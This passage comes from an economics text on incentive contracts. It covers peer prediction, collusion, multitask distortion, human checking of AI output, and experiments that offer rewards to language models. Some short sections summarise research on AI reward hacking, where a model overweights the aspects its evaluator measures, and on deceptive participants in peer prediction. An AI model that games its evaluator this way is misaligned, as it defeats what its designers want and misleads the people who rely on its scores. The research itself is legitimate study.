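The buyers could instead act as a single buyer. Bhaskar, Pyne and Saxena (2026), in *Contracts with Cooperating Principals*, observe that principals maximising their total payoff face the same problem as one principal with a combined objective. The paper studies principals who each need a separate action from the same agent and write a joint contract based on all the outcomes. With enough identical principals, the pooled outcomes are such good evidence of effort that the principals keep almost all the first-best surplus. Pooling doesn't help if the contract is linear, and it wouldn't help buyers who already hold copies of the same reports.

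In the data example, a joint buyer sets the total slope at 1.5, which lowers the total cost from 14.15 to 13.96. The two firms she represents still have to divide a wage bill of 8.96. If they bargain and agree to split the gains from having data in half, buyer 1 pays 5.65 and buyer 2 pays 3.31. The division now depends on the bargaining rule and on what each firm would lose without a deal.

Westenbroek and colleagues suggested in 2017 that a trusted third party might run the market. *Incentivizing Truthful Data Contributions in a Marketplace for Mean Estimation* (2025) studies such a broker, who sets prices for buyers and passes the revenue on to contributors. But it assumes that buyers don't behave strategically, and their strategic behaviour causes the problem here. Suppose a broker asks the two buyers how much they value accuracy, sets the slope that would be efficient if their answers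 were true, and divides the wage bill in proportion to those answers. If both are honest, buyer 2's total loss from payments and estimation error is 4.65. If she claims to value accuracy only 40% as much as she really does, her loss falls to 3.39.

A seller who can withhold the data has a stronger position. *Selling Training Data* (2026) considers a monopolist who sells data to buyers who have their own private data. The seller sets the terms, so the buyers don't have to agree on who pays, and a buyer who refuses to pay gets no data. But the seller has limited power to charge buyers different prices, because buyers can choose how to combine the purchased data with their own.

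In practice, buyers and sellers of AI training data usually negotiate terms case by case, according to *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025), which documents deals from 2020 to 2025. Most licences are non-exclusive, and buyers pay a premium for exclusivity. Many of the deals cover existing material, such as Reddit's posts, which Google licensed for $60 million a year. The price of such a licence doesn't have to motivate further effort, so these deals are only indirect evidence about how buyers would share the cost of new data.

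## How the contract fails in use

The proofs for these contracts assume that agents decide only how hard to work, that each decides alone, and that the principal knows how effort affects cost and outcome. They also assume that the measured outcome covers everything the principal wants. When one of these assumptions is wrong, agents may collect their pay without doing the work, or reject a contract they were expected to accept.

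### Invented reports

In Cai and colleagues' model, a worker chooses his effort but must report whatever estimate results. The squared-error contract depends heavily on this assumption, because it pays a worker more the closer his report is to a prediction made from other workers' reports.

Suppose the five workers in the earlier example, who face a slope of 2 and a fixed transfer of 3.33, agree to report 20 without using a sensor. Every prediction is then also 20, so every gap is zero and each worker gets the full 3.33. This is a Nash equilibrium because the contract never pays more than 3.33 and no worker bears any cost of effort. If they had all worked carefully, each would have averaged zero after subtracting that cost. The buyer pays 16.6 instead of 10.4 and learns nothing from the reports.

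Workers can gain by shirking without any agreement if there is an obvious guess. Suppose yesterday's pollution figure is public and today's level differs from it with a standard deviation of 1. A worker who reports yesterday's figure while his colleagues all work carefully expects 3.33 − 2 × (1 + 0.125) = 1.08. This is more than he expects from working carefully himself, so careful, honest work by everyone is no longer an equilibrium.

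At the planned effort, the squared gap between reports averages 0.625, so a much smaller average suggests that workers have agreed on a number. They can hide this by each adding random noise with a variance of 0.5 to that number. The reports then look exactly as they should, and each worker still gets 2.08 for doing nothing. The buyer can only be sure by checking some reports against answers she already knows, which she must pay to obtain.

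### Paying for agreement with peers

When known answers aren't available, the simplest repair is output agreement, a bonus for giving the same answer as a colleague. Liu and Chen (2016), in *Learning to Incentivize*, worked out how large the bonus must be when a good answer takes effort. Take a yes-or-no question that a careful worker gets right 90% of the time and a careless one 60%, and let care cost 1. If a worker's colleague is careful, care raises the worker's chance of a match from 58% to 82%, so the bonus must be at least 4.17. If the colleague is careless, care raises it only from 52% to 58%, so the bonus must be at least 16.7. Careful work therefore isn't dominant at a bonus of 4.17. Comparing each worker with the majority of a large group lowers the required bonus towards 3.33, because the majority is nearly always right.

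Output agreement also discourages honest reports of unusual results. Suppose a worker gets a high pollution reading and thinks there is a 40% chance that a colleague at the same spot got one too. If he expects the colleague to report honestly, he should report "low", because he thinks that has a 60% chance of matching.

Peer prediction, which Miller and colleagues introduced in 2005, deals with this problem. As *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) explains, it rewards a worker according to how well his report predicts the report of a randomly chosen colleague. A report of "high" counts as a forecast that the colleague will say "high" with a probability of 40%, and a report of "low" as a forecast of 10%. The buyer can grade these forecasts with the Brier rule, which gives twice the probability assigned to what happened, minus the sum of the squared probabilities:

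| Worker's report | Score if colleague reports high | Score if colleague reports low |
|---|---|---|
| High | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| Low | −0.62 | 0.98 |

If his colleague is honest, a worker with a high reading expects a score of 0.52 from reporting it truthfully and 0.34 from lying. With a low reading, he expects 0.82 and 0.64. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, although the buyer has to know the 40% and the 10% to set the scores. But everyone reporting "low" without looking is also an equilibrium, and each worker then scores 0.98, compared with an average of 0.78 when all are honest.

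The score must also depend on something the worker has observed. *Theorist Toolbox*, a paper on tools for using language models in economic theory research, describes a proposed scheme for eliciting honest grades that failed this condition. The scheme scored each grader on a quantity constructed to be independent of what he had seen, so it couldn't reward honesty, and an internal reviewer rejected it.

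Workers may also misreport when they have to turn a fine judgement into a coarse report. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) considers graders who should call an essay "high" if they rate its quality above 0.7. A grader who rates it at 0.71 may expect most colleagues to rate it slightly lower, and so report "low". Once such graders do this, the effective threshold rises, and graders just above the new threshold have the same reason to switch. The paper works out which thresholds are stable under several payment rules.

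### Workers who copy the same chatbot

Later versions of peer prediction remove the reward for always giving the same answer. They pay a worker for matching a colleague's answer to the same question and deduct pay for matching a colleague's answer to a different question. Workers who always say "yes" match in both cases and score zero. Careful workers who are right 90% of the time match on 82% of shared questions. If "yes" and "no" are equally common, they also match on 50% of different questions, so they score 0.32.

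If all the workers copy the same chatbot, they match on every shared question but on only half of the pairs of different questions, so they score 0.5, which is more than careful workers score. In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) have the buyer ask a chatbot the same questions and compare workers only across questions on which it gave the same answer. Pure copying then scores zero. Careful workers score about 0.20 if the chatbot is right 80% of the time, but only 0.013 if it is right 99% of the time. At 99%, the buyer would have to pay sixteen times as much per point to give them the same reward as at 80%.

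Zhang and colleagues tested their assumptions on two sets of subjective judgements and five common language models. When the buyer and the cheating workers used the same model, human answers were consistently more correlated with one another than copied answers were, after allowing for the buyer's sample. This is enough to detect workers who copy or guess on some questions and work honestly on the rest. But the copied answers were still somewhat correlated, so the method can't rule out more elaborate cheating, such as doing the work and mixing the result with the model's answer. Zhang and colleagues conclude that catching such cheating may require many known answers.

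### Agents who act together

A dominant strategy removes any gain from deviating alone, but a group may still gain by deviating together. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which uses peer prediction to evaluate and train language models without a stronger model as judge, proves its main results for a single deceptive participant and names collusion as an open problem. *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size* (2025) gives an example in which 40 of 100 agents agree to report the same answer whatever signals they get. Before they get their signals, they expect to gain from the plan. Afterward the plan fails, because those who get the opposite signal would lose by following it.

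Side payments can hold such a group together. For example, the two risk-averse agents whose outputs have a correlation of 0.8 each get a fixed 0.26 plus 0.74 times the amount by which their own output exceeds 80% of the other's. An effort of 0.74 is dominant, and neither agent expects any surplus. But every unit one agent produces reduces the other's pay by 0.59.

Suppose each agent promises to pay the other 0.59 for each unit he himself produces. These side payments cancel the deduction for the colleague's output, leaving each agent with 0.26 plus 0.15 times his own output. His best effort drops to 0.15. Allowing for effort and risk, each agent is 0.26 better off, while the principal's average profit of 0.37 per agent becomes a loss of 0.13. The dominance proof is correct for the principal's original contract, but it doesn't cover that contract combined with the side payments.

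If the agents can't enforce side payments, a promise to slack is fragile because either agent gains 0.17 by breaking it. Rasmusen (2005), in *Further Topics in Moral Hazard*, shows how much a principal can save when the agents remain rivals. A manager can investigate which of two production techniques is cheaper or pick one at random. Getting him to investigate costs the firm 4,185 if his pay depends only on his own results, but 2.72 if he faces a drastic punishment whenever a rival firm has lower costs. Rasmusen describes the two managers as being in a prisoner's dilemma, since both would rather not investigate. If each technique costs the same at both firms, they could escape this dilemma by agreeing always to use the same one.

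Collusion lowers output across the whole group, while the gaps between agents stay normal. A bad common shock has the same effect, so the principal needs a comparison from outside the group to tell the two apart. She can give up relative pay, which costs her 0.12 per agent in the example, or replace the colleague's output with a measure no agent can influence, such as a weather record, if she can find one that is equally informative.

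Under the squared-error contract, where the danger comes from invented reports, an agreement about effort alone would not harm the buyer in this way. A worker's variance raises his colleagues' combined expected penalty by a quarter as much as it raises his own, so five honest workers acting together would raise their efforts from 2.08 to 2.30.

### Wrong cost and variance functions

The buyer in the five-worker example sets her terms on the belief that each worker's variance is 4·exp(−e). If she is wrong about one of them, he still has a dominant effort, but not the one she planned. Suppose his variance is really 4·exp(−e/2), so that care improves his readings half as fast. At a slope of 2, his marginal gain from effort is 4·exp(−e/2), which equals his marginal cost of 1 at an effort of 2·ln 4, or 2.77. The table compares him with a worker of the expected kind and with one whose readings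 improve twice as fast:

| True variance | Best effort | Resulting variance | Worker's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4·exp(−e/2) | 2.77 | 1 | −1.69 |
| 4·exp(−e) | 2.08 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4·exp(−2e) | 1.39 | 0.25 | 1.19 |

The slow worker works harder than planned, delivers twice the variance and loses 1.69 by accepting, so he refuses if he knows his own ability. The fast worker accepts and keeps 1.19. The buyer therefore tends to hire people whose ability she has underestimated, and she overpays them.

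Refusals are one sign of the mistake. If the slow worker signs anyway, his squared gaps average 1.125 instead of 0.625. If the errors are normally distributed, the buyer needs about 20 of his reports to tell the two averages apart with reasonable confidence.

She can then use what she has learned to correct the contract. By the earlier formula, a worker whose variance function is 4·exp(−γe) produces a variance of 1/(aγ) at slope a, so a variance of 1 at a slope of 2 means that γ is 0.5. If each unit of his variance costs her 2, a slope of 2 is right for any γ, and she only has to raise the fixed transfer from 3.33 to 5.02. If she needs a variance of 0.5, she has to raise both the slope, to 4, and the transfer.

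The buyer can't infer the agent's starting variance from the reports, because it doesn't affect the agent's final accuracy. To learn it, the buyer would have to lower the transfer until the agent refuses.

A worker who expects the buyer to revise the terms has a reason to hide his ability, which economists call the ratchet effect. The fast worker could aim for a variance of 0.5 to pass as an ordinary one. He would then keep a surplus of 1.04 in every round, instead of getting 1.19 once and nothing after the buyer learns his ability. The buyer can prevent this by basing each worker's terms on other workers' results, but the terms will then be wrong for anyone unlike them.

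Liu and Chen propose a way to learn the right bonus under output agreement when the buyer knows only the highest possible cost of effort. The buyer asks workers for their costs and adjusts the bonus from task to task. Liu and Chen prove that workers report their costs truthfully in equilibrium, and they bound the buyer's loss relative to someone who knew the distribution of costs from the start. In their model, however, each worker draws a new cost for every task, so reporting a low cost now reveals little about the worker's later costs. Workers whose costs stayed low would have more reason to hide them. Liu and Chen also expect collusion to be much harder to rule out when the same workers keep returning.

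### Tasks the contract doesn't measure

A school can measure test results more easily than curiosity or creative thinking. Holmstrom and Milgrom begin their 1991 paper with the dispute over paying teachers by test scores, and they use a model to show when such pay does more harm than good.

Let e₁ be effort on the measured task and e₂ effort on the unmeasured one, worth v₁ and v₂ per unit to the principal. A simple cost function for their model is

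k(e₁, e₂) = (e₁² + e₂²)/2 + g·e₁·e₂ − (e₁ + e₂)

The number g, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the tasks compete, because effort on one raises the marginal cost of the other. The last term means that the agent enjoys some of each task and will do some of both for a fixed wage. If the contract pays c + a·y, where y is e₁ plus noise, he chooses efforts that satisfy

e₁ + g·e₂ = 1 + a and e₂ + g·e₁ = 1

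Each unit of slope raises e₁ by 1/(1 − g²) and lowers e₂ by g times as much. With risk aversion r and noise variance σ², the best slope is

a = (v₁ − g·v₂)/(1 + rσ²(1 − g²))

The numerator is the value of the measured work minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. The best slope is zero when v₁ = g·v₂, however accurate the measure is. For g = 0.5, v₁ = 1, r = 2 and σ² = 0.5:

| Value of the unmeasured task | Best slope | Measured effort | Unmeasured effort |
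|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.57 | 1.43 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 1.05 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 3 | −0.29 | 0.29 | 0.86 |

In the last row, the principal would like to pay the agent less when his measured result is better. If the agent can lower that result at no cost, a negative slope only gives him a reason to do so, and her best option is a fixed wage.

A fixed wage is also best when the agent can move his attention freely between tasks and the unmeasured task is essential. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why home remodelling contracts rarely reward finishing on time. Any bonus for speed would draw all the builder's attention away from courtesy and detail, even if he were risk neutral.

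These results depend on what the agent does without a bonus. Rasmusen compares an agent who must divide his day between two tasks with one who can also idle. On a fixed wage, the agent who cannot idle splits his time equally, so rewarding one task takes time from the other. The agent who can idle works on neither task, so rewarding the measured one reduces only his leisure. A principal should therefore find out how much unmeasured work she gets under a fixed wage before she rejects incentives.

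A sign of this failure is that measured results improve after a rise in the slope, but complaints, repairs or staff departures also increase. If the tasks can be separated, Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving the measurable work to one person with strong incentives and the rest to another on a fixed wage. The principal can also restrict the activities that compete for the agent's attention, though this takes away some freedom the agent values. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that a salesperson on commission needs fewer such rules than an official on a fixed salary.

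Another repair is to add a subjective assessment of the work that no formula captures. No court can enforce it, so the agent has to trust the firm to pay. *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1993) finds that good objective measures can undermine this trust, because a firm that breaks its promise can still base pay on them. In other cases, better objective measures make the relationship more valuable and so support the promise.

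### Measures that reward the wrong effort

Even a single, precise measure can reward the wrong effort. George Baker showed in a 1992 model that incentives should be weaker when the effort that raises the measure differs from the effort that creates value.

Suppose a salesman can win lasting customers or book orders that customers later cancel. A unit of either effort adds 1 to recorded sales, but only the first kind has value to the firm, and his cost is (e₁² + e₂²)/2. If the contract's slope is a, he puts a units of effort into each activity. The surplus is then a − a², which peaks at 0.25 when the slope is 0.5. The first-best surplus is 0.5, so distortion loses half of it even without noise or risk aversion. In general, the best contract achieves a fraction cos²θ of the first-best surplus, where θ is the angle between the efforts' effects on the measure and their effects on value, which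 is 45 degrees in this example.

The sign of this problem is that recorded sales rise without a matching rise in revenue. Deducting cancelled orders would restore the first best, but if the agent is risk-averse, any noise in the measure of cancellations would add to the risk the firm has to pay the agent to bear.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to AI systems, whose training rewards only some aspects of quality. Their agent divides a fixed budget of effort among these aspects. It gives measured aspects a weight that mixes the evaluator's priorities with the designer's, and unmeasured aspects only a fraction of the designer's weight. Suppose two aspects matter equally, quality rises with the square root of effort, and the unmeasured aspect gets half the weight of the measured one. The agent then spends 80% of its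 effort on the measured aspect instead of 50%.

Wang and Huang's conclusion that such distortion is inevitable follows almost directly from their assumption that the agent gives unmeasured aspects less weight. Their index, which compares each aspect's weight in the agent's choices with its true value, is more useful. Designers can examine the program that scores a model's answers, so they could estimate before release which aspects the model will overdo. They would still have to estimate how closely the model follows the evaluator from its behaviour.

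### Results that barely depend on effort

The slope needed to motivate an agent grows as his contribution to the outcome shrinks. Someone who checks the work of a nearly perfect AI system usually contributes very little. Yin, Su and Li (2026) study this case in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, building on work by Bastani and Cachon.

The AI system is wrong with probability p. In the simplest version, a worker who makes effort e, at a cost of e²/2, catches and corrects an error with probability e. The final answer is then right with probability 1 − p(1 − e). If the contract pays a for each right answer, the worker's best effort is a·p. To get an effort of 0.5, the principal has to pay 0.5/p:

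| AI error rate | Payment per right answer | Expected pay per task |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 4.75 |
| 1% | 50 | 49.75 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 499.75 |

The effort itself costs 0.125 in every row. Almost all of the pay rewards the worker for answers that the AI system got right.

Yin and colleagues prove that for risk-neutral workers and payments linear in the number of right answers, expected pay must grow at least in proportion to 1/p. For accuracy-based pay in general, including bonuses for whole batches and random spot checks, they prove a much weaker lower bound, which grows like log(1/p) when workers are risk-neutral. Between the first and last rows, log(1/p) triples while 1/p rises a hundredfold.

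The failure is hard to see in the results. With an AI error rate of 1%, a worker who approves everything unread delivers 99% accuracy, compared with 99.5% at an effort of 0.5. The difference is one error per 200 tasks, so the effort is worth its cost only if each error causes at least 25 in damage.

To restore the incentive, Yin and colleagues make a random fraction ρ of tasks "sentinel tasks", in which the principal shows the worker a wrong AI answer whose correction she already knows and pays him a bonus B if he fixes it. His optimal effort is ρB, whatever the AI system's own error rate. With one sentinel in ten tasks and a bonus of 5, his effort is 0.5 and the expected bonus is 0.25 per task. The drawback is that the worker spends a tenth of his time on tasks with known answers, which someone has to prepare.

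### How far the collapse result reaches

The 1/p result depends on Yin and colleagues' assumption of limited liability, which rules out negative payments. At an error rate of 1%, a risk-neutral worker with savings could pay a deposit of 49.6 for each task and get 50 for a right answer. On average, he would just cover his effort cost, though he would lose the deposit once in 200 tasks.

The logarithmic bound assumes that a single payment rule must work at every error rate. A principal who knows the rate can pay less. If it is 1%, she can pay 82 for a batch of 100 answers if all of them are right, and nothing otherwise. The worker again chooses an effort of 0.5 and expects about 0.50 per task, a hundredth of the cost of paying for each answer separately. At 0.1%, a batch of 1,000 leads to the same effort and expected pay per task. But the principal has to check every answer in the batch, and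 the worker goes unpaid for about 39% of batches.

Both results also assume that pay can depend only on whether the final answer is right. A principal who provides the AI tool can see the tool's original answer, so she could pay only for corrections. At a 1% error rate, a bonus of 50 per correction costs 0.25 per task, the same as with sentinels. But she would have to check about 100 answers to find each natural error, while she already knows where the planted errors are, so the main advantage of sentinels is that they require less checking.

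Sentinels work only if workers can't recognise them without doing the job. Yin and colleagues recommend reusing the AI system's past mistakes, because invented ones may look different. If a worker thinks that an ordinary task has an 8% rather than a 10% chance of being a sentinel, his effort falls from 0.5 to 0.4. If he can spot every sentinel at a glance, he makes no effort on the other tasks.

In simulations, Yin and colleagues' full method, which also chooses which items to send to workers, needed about 80% less money than the alternatives on survey data and 70% less on protein data for equally precise estimates. It still did better when workers were a fifth less suspicious of ordinary tasks, and when they made only 25% to 75% of the predicted effort. Apart from these changes, though, the simulated workers always followed the model's formula. The method also divides by the share of errors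 that workers are expected to catch, so if they catch half as many as expected, it corrects only half of the AI system's bias. The principal can avoid this by dividing instead by the share of planted errors that workers actually catch.

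## Whether people and AI agents respond as predicted

The workers in Yin and colleagues' simulations follow the model's formula because the researchers programmed them to. Real workers follow it less reliably. Field and laboratory studies mostly support the prediction that a steeper slope raises effort. They also suggest that a larger fixed transfer has little lasting effect on effort, though cutting the transfer can reduce effort substantially. People fail to play dominant strategies often enough that a designer should plan for it. The evidence on language models is recent and limited.

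### Paying by the windscreen and by the tree

*Performance Pay and Productivity* (Lazear, 1996) studied Safelite Glass, the largest installer of car windscreens in the United States, as it moved its fitters from hourly wages to piece rates. The data cover 3,707 fitters over 19 months in 1994 and 1995. Before the change, fitters earned about $11 an hour however many windscreens they fitted. Afterwards they earned about $20 per windscreen, or the old hourly wage if that came to more.

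After allowing for the month and year, output per fitter rose by 0.36 on a logarithmic scale. Lazear reads this as 36%, but the exact conversion is about 43%, and the published version, *Performance Pay and Productivity* (2000), gives 44%. Part of the rise came from changes in who worked there. To isolate the effect on effort, Lazear compared each fitter with himself before and after the switch. This leaves a rise of 0.20 on the same scale, or about 22%, so a little over half of the gain came from the same people doing more. Their pay rose by about half as much as their output.

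The switch wasn't randomised. New managers introduced it along with other changes, and Lazear's controls for month and year remove only the effects that all fitters shared. The contract also wasn't quite linear, because in a week when a fitter's piece-rate earnings fell short of the guarantee, one more windscreen earned him nothing extra. Many fitters were in that position. Piece rates might have encouraged careless work, so Safelite made any fitter whose windscreen broke replace it in his own time and pay for the glass.

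In *Piece Rates, Fixed Wages and Incentives* (Shearer, 2004), a tree-planting firm in British Columbia randomly assigned nine of its planters to piece rates or a fixed daily wage, and each worked an equal number of days under both. The planters didn't know they were in an experiment. The firm told them it hadn't yet agreed a price per tree for some of the land. Over 120 planter-days, they averaged 1,256 trees a day on piece rates and 1,037 on the fixed wage, a gain of about 20%. Each tree cost the firm 13% less in wages under piece rates.

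The gain varied a good deal with the land:

| Piece rate per tree | Trees a day on piece rates | Trees a day on a fixed wage | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.17 | 1,390 | 1,157 | 20% |
| $0.18 | 1,501 | 1,142 | 31% |
| $0.20 | 944 | 873 | 8% |

The highest rate produced the smallest gain, but this isn't evidence against the theory. The firm pays more per tree where it expects planting to be harder, so the rows differ in expected difficulty as well as in slope. All nine planters averaged more trees on piece rates, with gains from under 2% to about 40%. They are a small sample, and an unusual one because they had already chosen to work for a piece-rate firm. We can't tell from Shearer's experiment how they would have behaved after a year on fixed wages.

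At a slope of zero, the simplest model's formula, e = a/κ, predicts no effort, yet planters on the fixed wage still planted 83% as many trees as under the piece rate. They had a supervisor and could lose their jobs. In Lazear's model of hourly pay, the firm dismisses anyone whose output falls below a minimum, so even an hourly wage depends on output to some extent. So a firm that replaces fixed pay with a piece rate usually isn't starting from a slope of zero.

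### Changing the slope itself

Both of those studies compare a piece rate with a fixed wage. In *Moral Hazard*, Burchardi, Gulesci and colleagues (2019) varied the slope directly, in a trial with tenant farmers in Uganda. All the tenants first agreed to hand over half of their harvest. The researchers then let a random group keep 75%, so the better terms couldn't have affected who signed up. These tenants used more inputs, grew riskier crops and produced 60% more than those who kept half.

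With a quadratic effort cost, raising the slope from 0.5 to 0.75 should raise effort by 50%. The result is close to that, but the comparison is loose because the tenants changed what they grew as well as how hard they worked. They shifted to riskier crops, which shows that a contract can also change which risks an agent takes.

In *Incentives, Selection and Productivity in Labor Markets*, Guiteras and Jack also randomised the slope, among casual labourers in rural Malawi. Workers revealed the lowest piece rate they would accept, and the actual rate then varied at random, so people with the same minimum could be compared at different rates. A higher rate raised output.

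Paying a very small amount for results can apparently reduce output compared with paying nothing for them, perhaps because a token payment changes how people see the task. In *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini gave students a 50-question test. Students who received nothing for right answers got about 28 right on average. Those who received a tenth of a shekel for each got about 23, while two larger payments both produced about 34. Lazear's claim that the Safelite data refute the idea that paying for results can reduce output is too strong, since the data come from one firm and one generous piece rate.

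### When a bonus changes nothing

Results from online crowdsourcing are less consistent than those from planting trees or fitting windscreens, partly because buyers there usually want accuracy as well as quantity. Mason and Watts (2009), in *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"*, found that workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk did more tasks when each task paid more, but were no more accurate. Workers on higher rates also thought their work was worth more, so they felt no better paid.

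That experiment varied the payment per task, whereas *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Slivkins and colleagues, 2015) reports randomised trials of bonuses for good work on the same platform. The bonuses improved quality in some tasks, such as proofreading, where a worker who looks harder finds more errors. They had no effect on quality in other tasks, because extra effort did little to improve the answers. Where bonuses worked, the exact pass mark for earning one mattered little, but the bonus had to be large enough for workers to notice.

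The theory predicts this when the marginal contribution of effort is close to zero. A buyer can check for this cheaply before designing a contract by seeing whether people who spend longer on the task do better. Ho and colleagues also found signs that workers expect buyers to reject very poor work. An ordinary crowdsourcing fee therefore already gives workers some incentive, as the planters' fixed wage did, and adding an explicit bonus may change less than the buyer expects.

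A more recent difficulty is that participants may earn a bonus by having AI do the work. *Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 language models on eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers, decoding letters and counting zeros in a grid. The best single models got 82.5% right, and choosing the best model for each task would have raised this to 93%. At 25 cents per right answer, every model would have earned its user more than it cost to run. An unsupervised online trial that finds a strong response to piece rates may now be measuring how many participants thought it worthwhile to use a chatbot.

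### Fixed pay and effort

The Ugandan trial also tested the fixed transfer. Another randomly chosen group of tenants kept 50% of the harvest and received an extra lump sum, which was fixed for some and depended on chance for others. The extra income had at most a small effect on output. This is good evidence for the theory, because the same trial found a large response to the slope.

In laboratory experiments on gift exchange, by contrast, workers exert more effort than self-interest predicts. In the best-known early experiment, reported in *Does Fairness Prevent Market Clearing?* (Fehr, Kirchsteiger and Riedl, 1993), some participants offered wages, and others accepted them and then chose how much effort to exert. Effort was costly and didn't affect the wage, so a self-interested worker would accept any worthwhile wage and then do the minimum. Workers instead chose more effort when the wage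 was higher, and average effort was well above the minimum. Employers anticipated this and offered generous wages.

If that held in ordinary jobs, c would affect effort as well as acceptance, and a principal who took back the agent's whole surplus through the fixed transfer would get less effort. Gneezy and List (2006), in *Putting Behavioral Economics to Work*, tested this in the field. They hired 19 students to enter library data for six hours at $12 an hour, and told some of them on arrival that they would get $20 instead. The students who got the raise entered about a quarter more in the first 90 minutes, but there was no reliable difference after that. A second experiment, with door-to-door fundraisers, also found an early gain that disappeared within the day. The samples are tiny, so the experiments could have missed a small lasting effect, but the employer in the library experiment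 paid two-thirds more per hour for a temporary gain.

In *Do Wage Cuts Damage Work Morale?* (2013), Kube, Maréchal and Puppe recruited people for library work who expected to earn €15 an hour. Some were told on arrival that they would get €20, and others €10. The raise had no effect on output, but the cut reduced it by more than 20%, and the reduction lasted. The drop was about as large as the gain Safelite or the tree-planting firm got from introducing piece rates.

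The prediction that c does not affect the agent's effort seems a fair approximation when c is part of the terms he first accepts, but a poor one when the principal lowers c afterwards. This matters for a buyer who wants to revise transfers as she learns about her workers' abilities, because in the formulas cutting a worker's transfer takes back his surplus without changing his effort.

The other half of the prediction, that c decides who accepts, also needs qualifying, because the slope affects who wants the job too. Lazear found that Safelite's switch raised turnover overall by about 0.7 percentage points a month, but lowered it relative to the rest for highly productive fitters, who had the most to gain from piece rates. Among the labourers in Malawi, by contrast, higher piece rates attracted men who were less productive on average. Guiteras and Jack suggest that imperfections in the local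 labour market undermine the usual sorting. A principal therefore can't always count on a steep slope to attract better agents.

### Playing a dominant strategy

When a team's output is the sum of its members' efforts and they share it equally, each member has a dominant effort well below the efficient one. Nalbantian and Schotter (1997), in *Productivity under Group Incentives*, tested this in the laboratory with groups of six. Participants began above the dominant effort and drifted towards it over repeated rounds, so the prediction was more accurate for later rounds than for early ones.

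Nalbantian and Schotter then moved groups to other schemes. Those that paid out only if the group reached a target have several equilibria, and how a group had worked together under the previous scheme influenced how it did under these schemes. Competition between teams produced more effort than targets did. Monitoring individuals also worked, but only when the chance of a check was high, which makes monitoring expensive.

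Workers on a British fruit farm worked more slowly for one another's sake. *Social Preferences and the Response to Incentives* (Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul, 2005) studies 142 pickers there. At first, their rate per kilo fell as the average productivity of everyone in the field rose. If all the pickers had worked half as fast, the rate would have doubled and each would have earned the same for less effort. With dozens of people in a field, one picker hardly affects the average, so a self-interested picker should have ignored the effect on the rate. When the farm switched to an ordinary piece rate halfway through the season, productivity rose by at least 50%.

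The change wasn't randomised, but there is convincing evidence that the pickers were cooperating. They held back more when they worked beside friends. They didn't hold back on a crop that grew too tall for them to see one another, which suggests that they were enforcing restraint and not just being kind. The old scheme didn't give anyone a strictly dominant effort, since the rate depended on how fast the others picked. The lesson still applies to schemes that do, because a proof of dominance compares only an agent's own pay with his own effort cost, and he may also care about his colleagues or fear their disapproval.

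People's dislike of unequal treatment could have the same effect on Winter's contract, which pays identical agents different amounts so that they can rely on one another to work. Goerg, Kube and Zultan tested this in *Treating Equals Unequally* (2010), using laboratory teams of three. When the members' efforts were complements, unequal rewards helped the team coordinate and so raised effort, as Winter's theory predicts. The benefit depended heavily on how the efforts combined. Any resentment was evidently too weak to cancel it, although the participants were strangers in a laboratory, and colleagues who compare pay for years might react differently.

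### Dominant strategies that are hard to see

Some people miss a dominant strategy because they don't recognise it. The clearest evidence comes from auctions and allocation schemes, where people choose what to report rather than how hard to work. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, the dominant strategy is to bid one's true value, but Kagel, Harstad and Levin (1987) found that laboratory bidders persistently bid more. When the price instead rose until only one bidder was left, bidders soon learned the dominant strategy of staying in until the price reached their value.

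Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, attributes the difference to the reasoning each auction requires. In the rising auction, at any point where a bidder could depart from the dominant strategy, the best result of departing is no better than the worst result of following it. In the sealed-bid auction, the bidder must compare the strategies case by case. Li ran a similar comparison with people choosing prizes in a random order. About a third of games ended differently than they would have under dominant play when people submitted rankings in advance, compared with fewer than a tenth when they picked in turn.

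Some people fail to play a dominant strategy even when the stakes are large. Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer (2021), in *The Limits of Incentives in Economic Matching Procedures*, examined applications to graduate psychology programmes in Israel. Nearly a fifth of applicants said they preferred a programme without a scholarship to the same programme with one, or left the scholarship option off their list, although telling the truth was a dominant strategy.

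The squared-error contract is hard to understand in this sense, and workers would learn slowly from experience. Among the five workers who face a slope of 2 and whose best effort is 2.08, one who cuts his effort by a third, to 1.39, loses 0.31 per report on average. But the payments are so noisy that, with normal errors, he would need more than 500 reports at each effort level to distinguish this loss clearly from chance. A buyer who uses this contract should therefore tell workers which effort is best for them and show them why.

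### Promising a language model a reward

Researchers have started to offer incentives to language models, usually by describing them in the prompt. Belotti and colleagues told 23 models either that they would earn 50 cents for each correct answer or that they would not be paid. Accuracy was 68.6% with the promise and 68.1% without it. Telling the models to behave as human participants made no difference either. Each condition had about 3,700 answers, so an overall improvement of more than two or three percentage points would probably have shown up. The models received no actual money, and on some tasks, such as addition, they had no room to improve.

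Belotti and colleagues conclude that a model has no effort level to adjust and always does its best. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, give good reason to doubt this. They first asked seven models to choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, such as saving people of one nationality or another, and worked out each model's consistent ranking of the outcomes. Then they gave the models writing tasks, framed as contests in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Other models judged the entries without knowing what was at stake.

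| What differed between the two prompts | How often the first entry won |
|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranked high, against one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| An instruction to try hard, against none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome, against no outcome | 40.5% |

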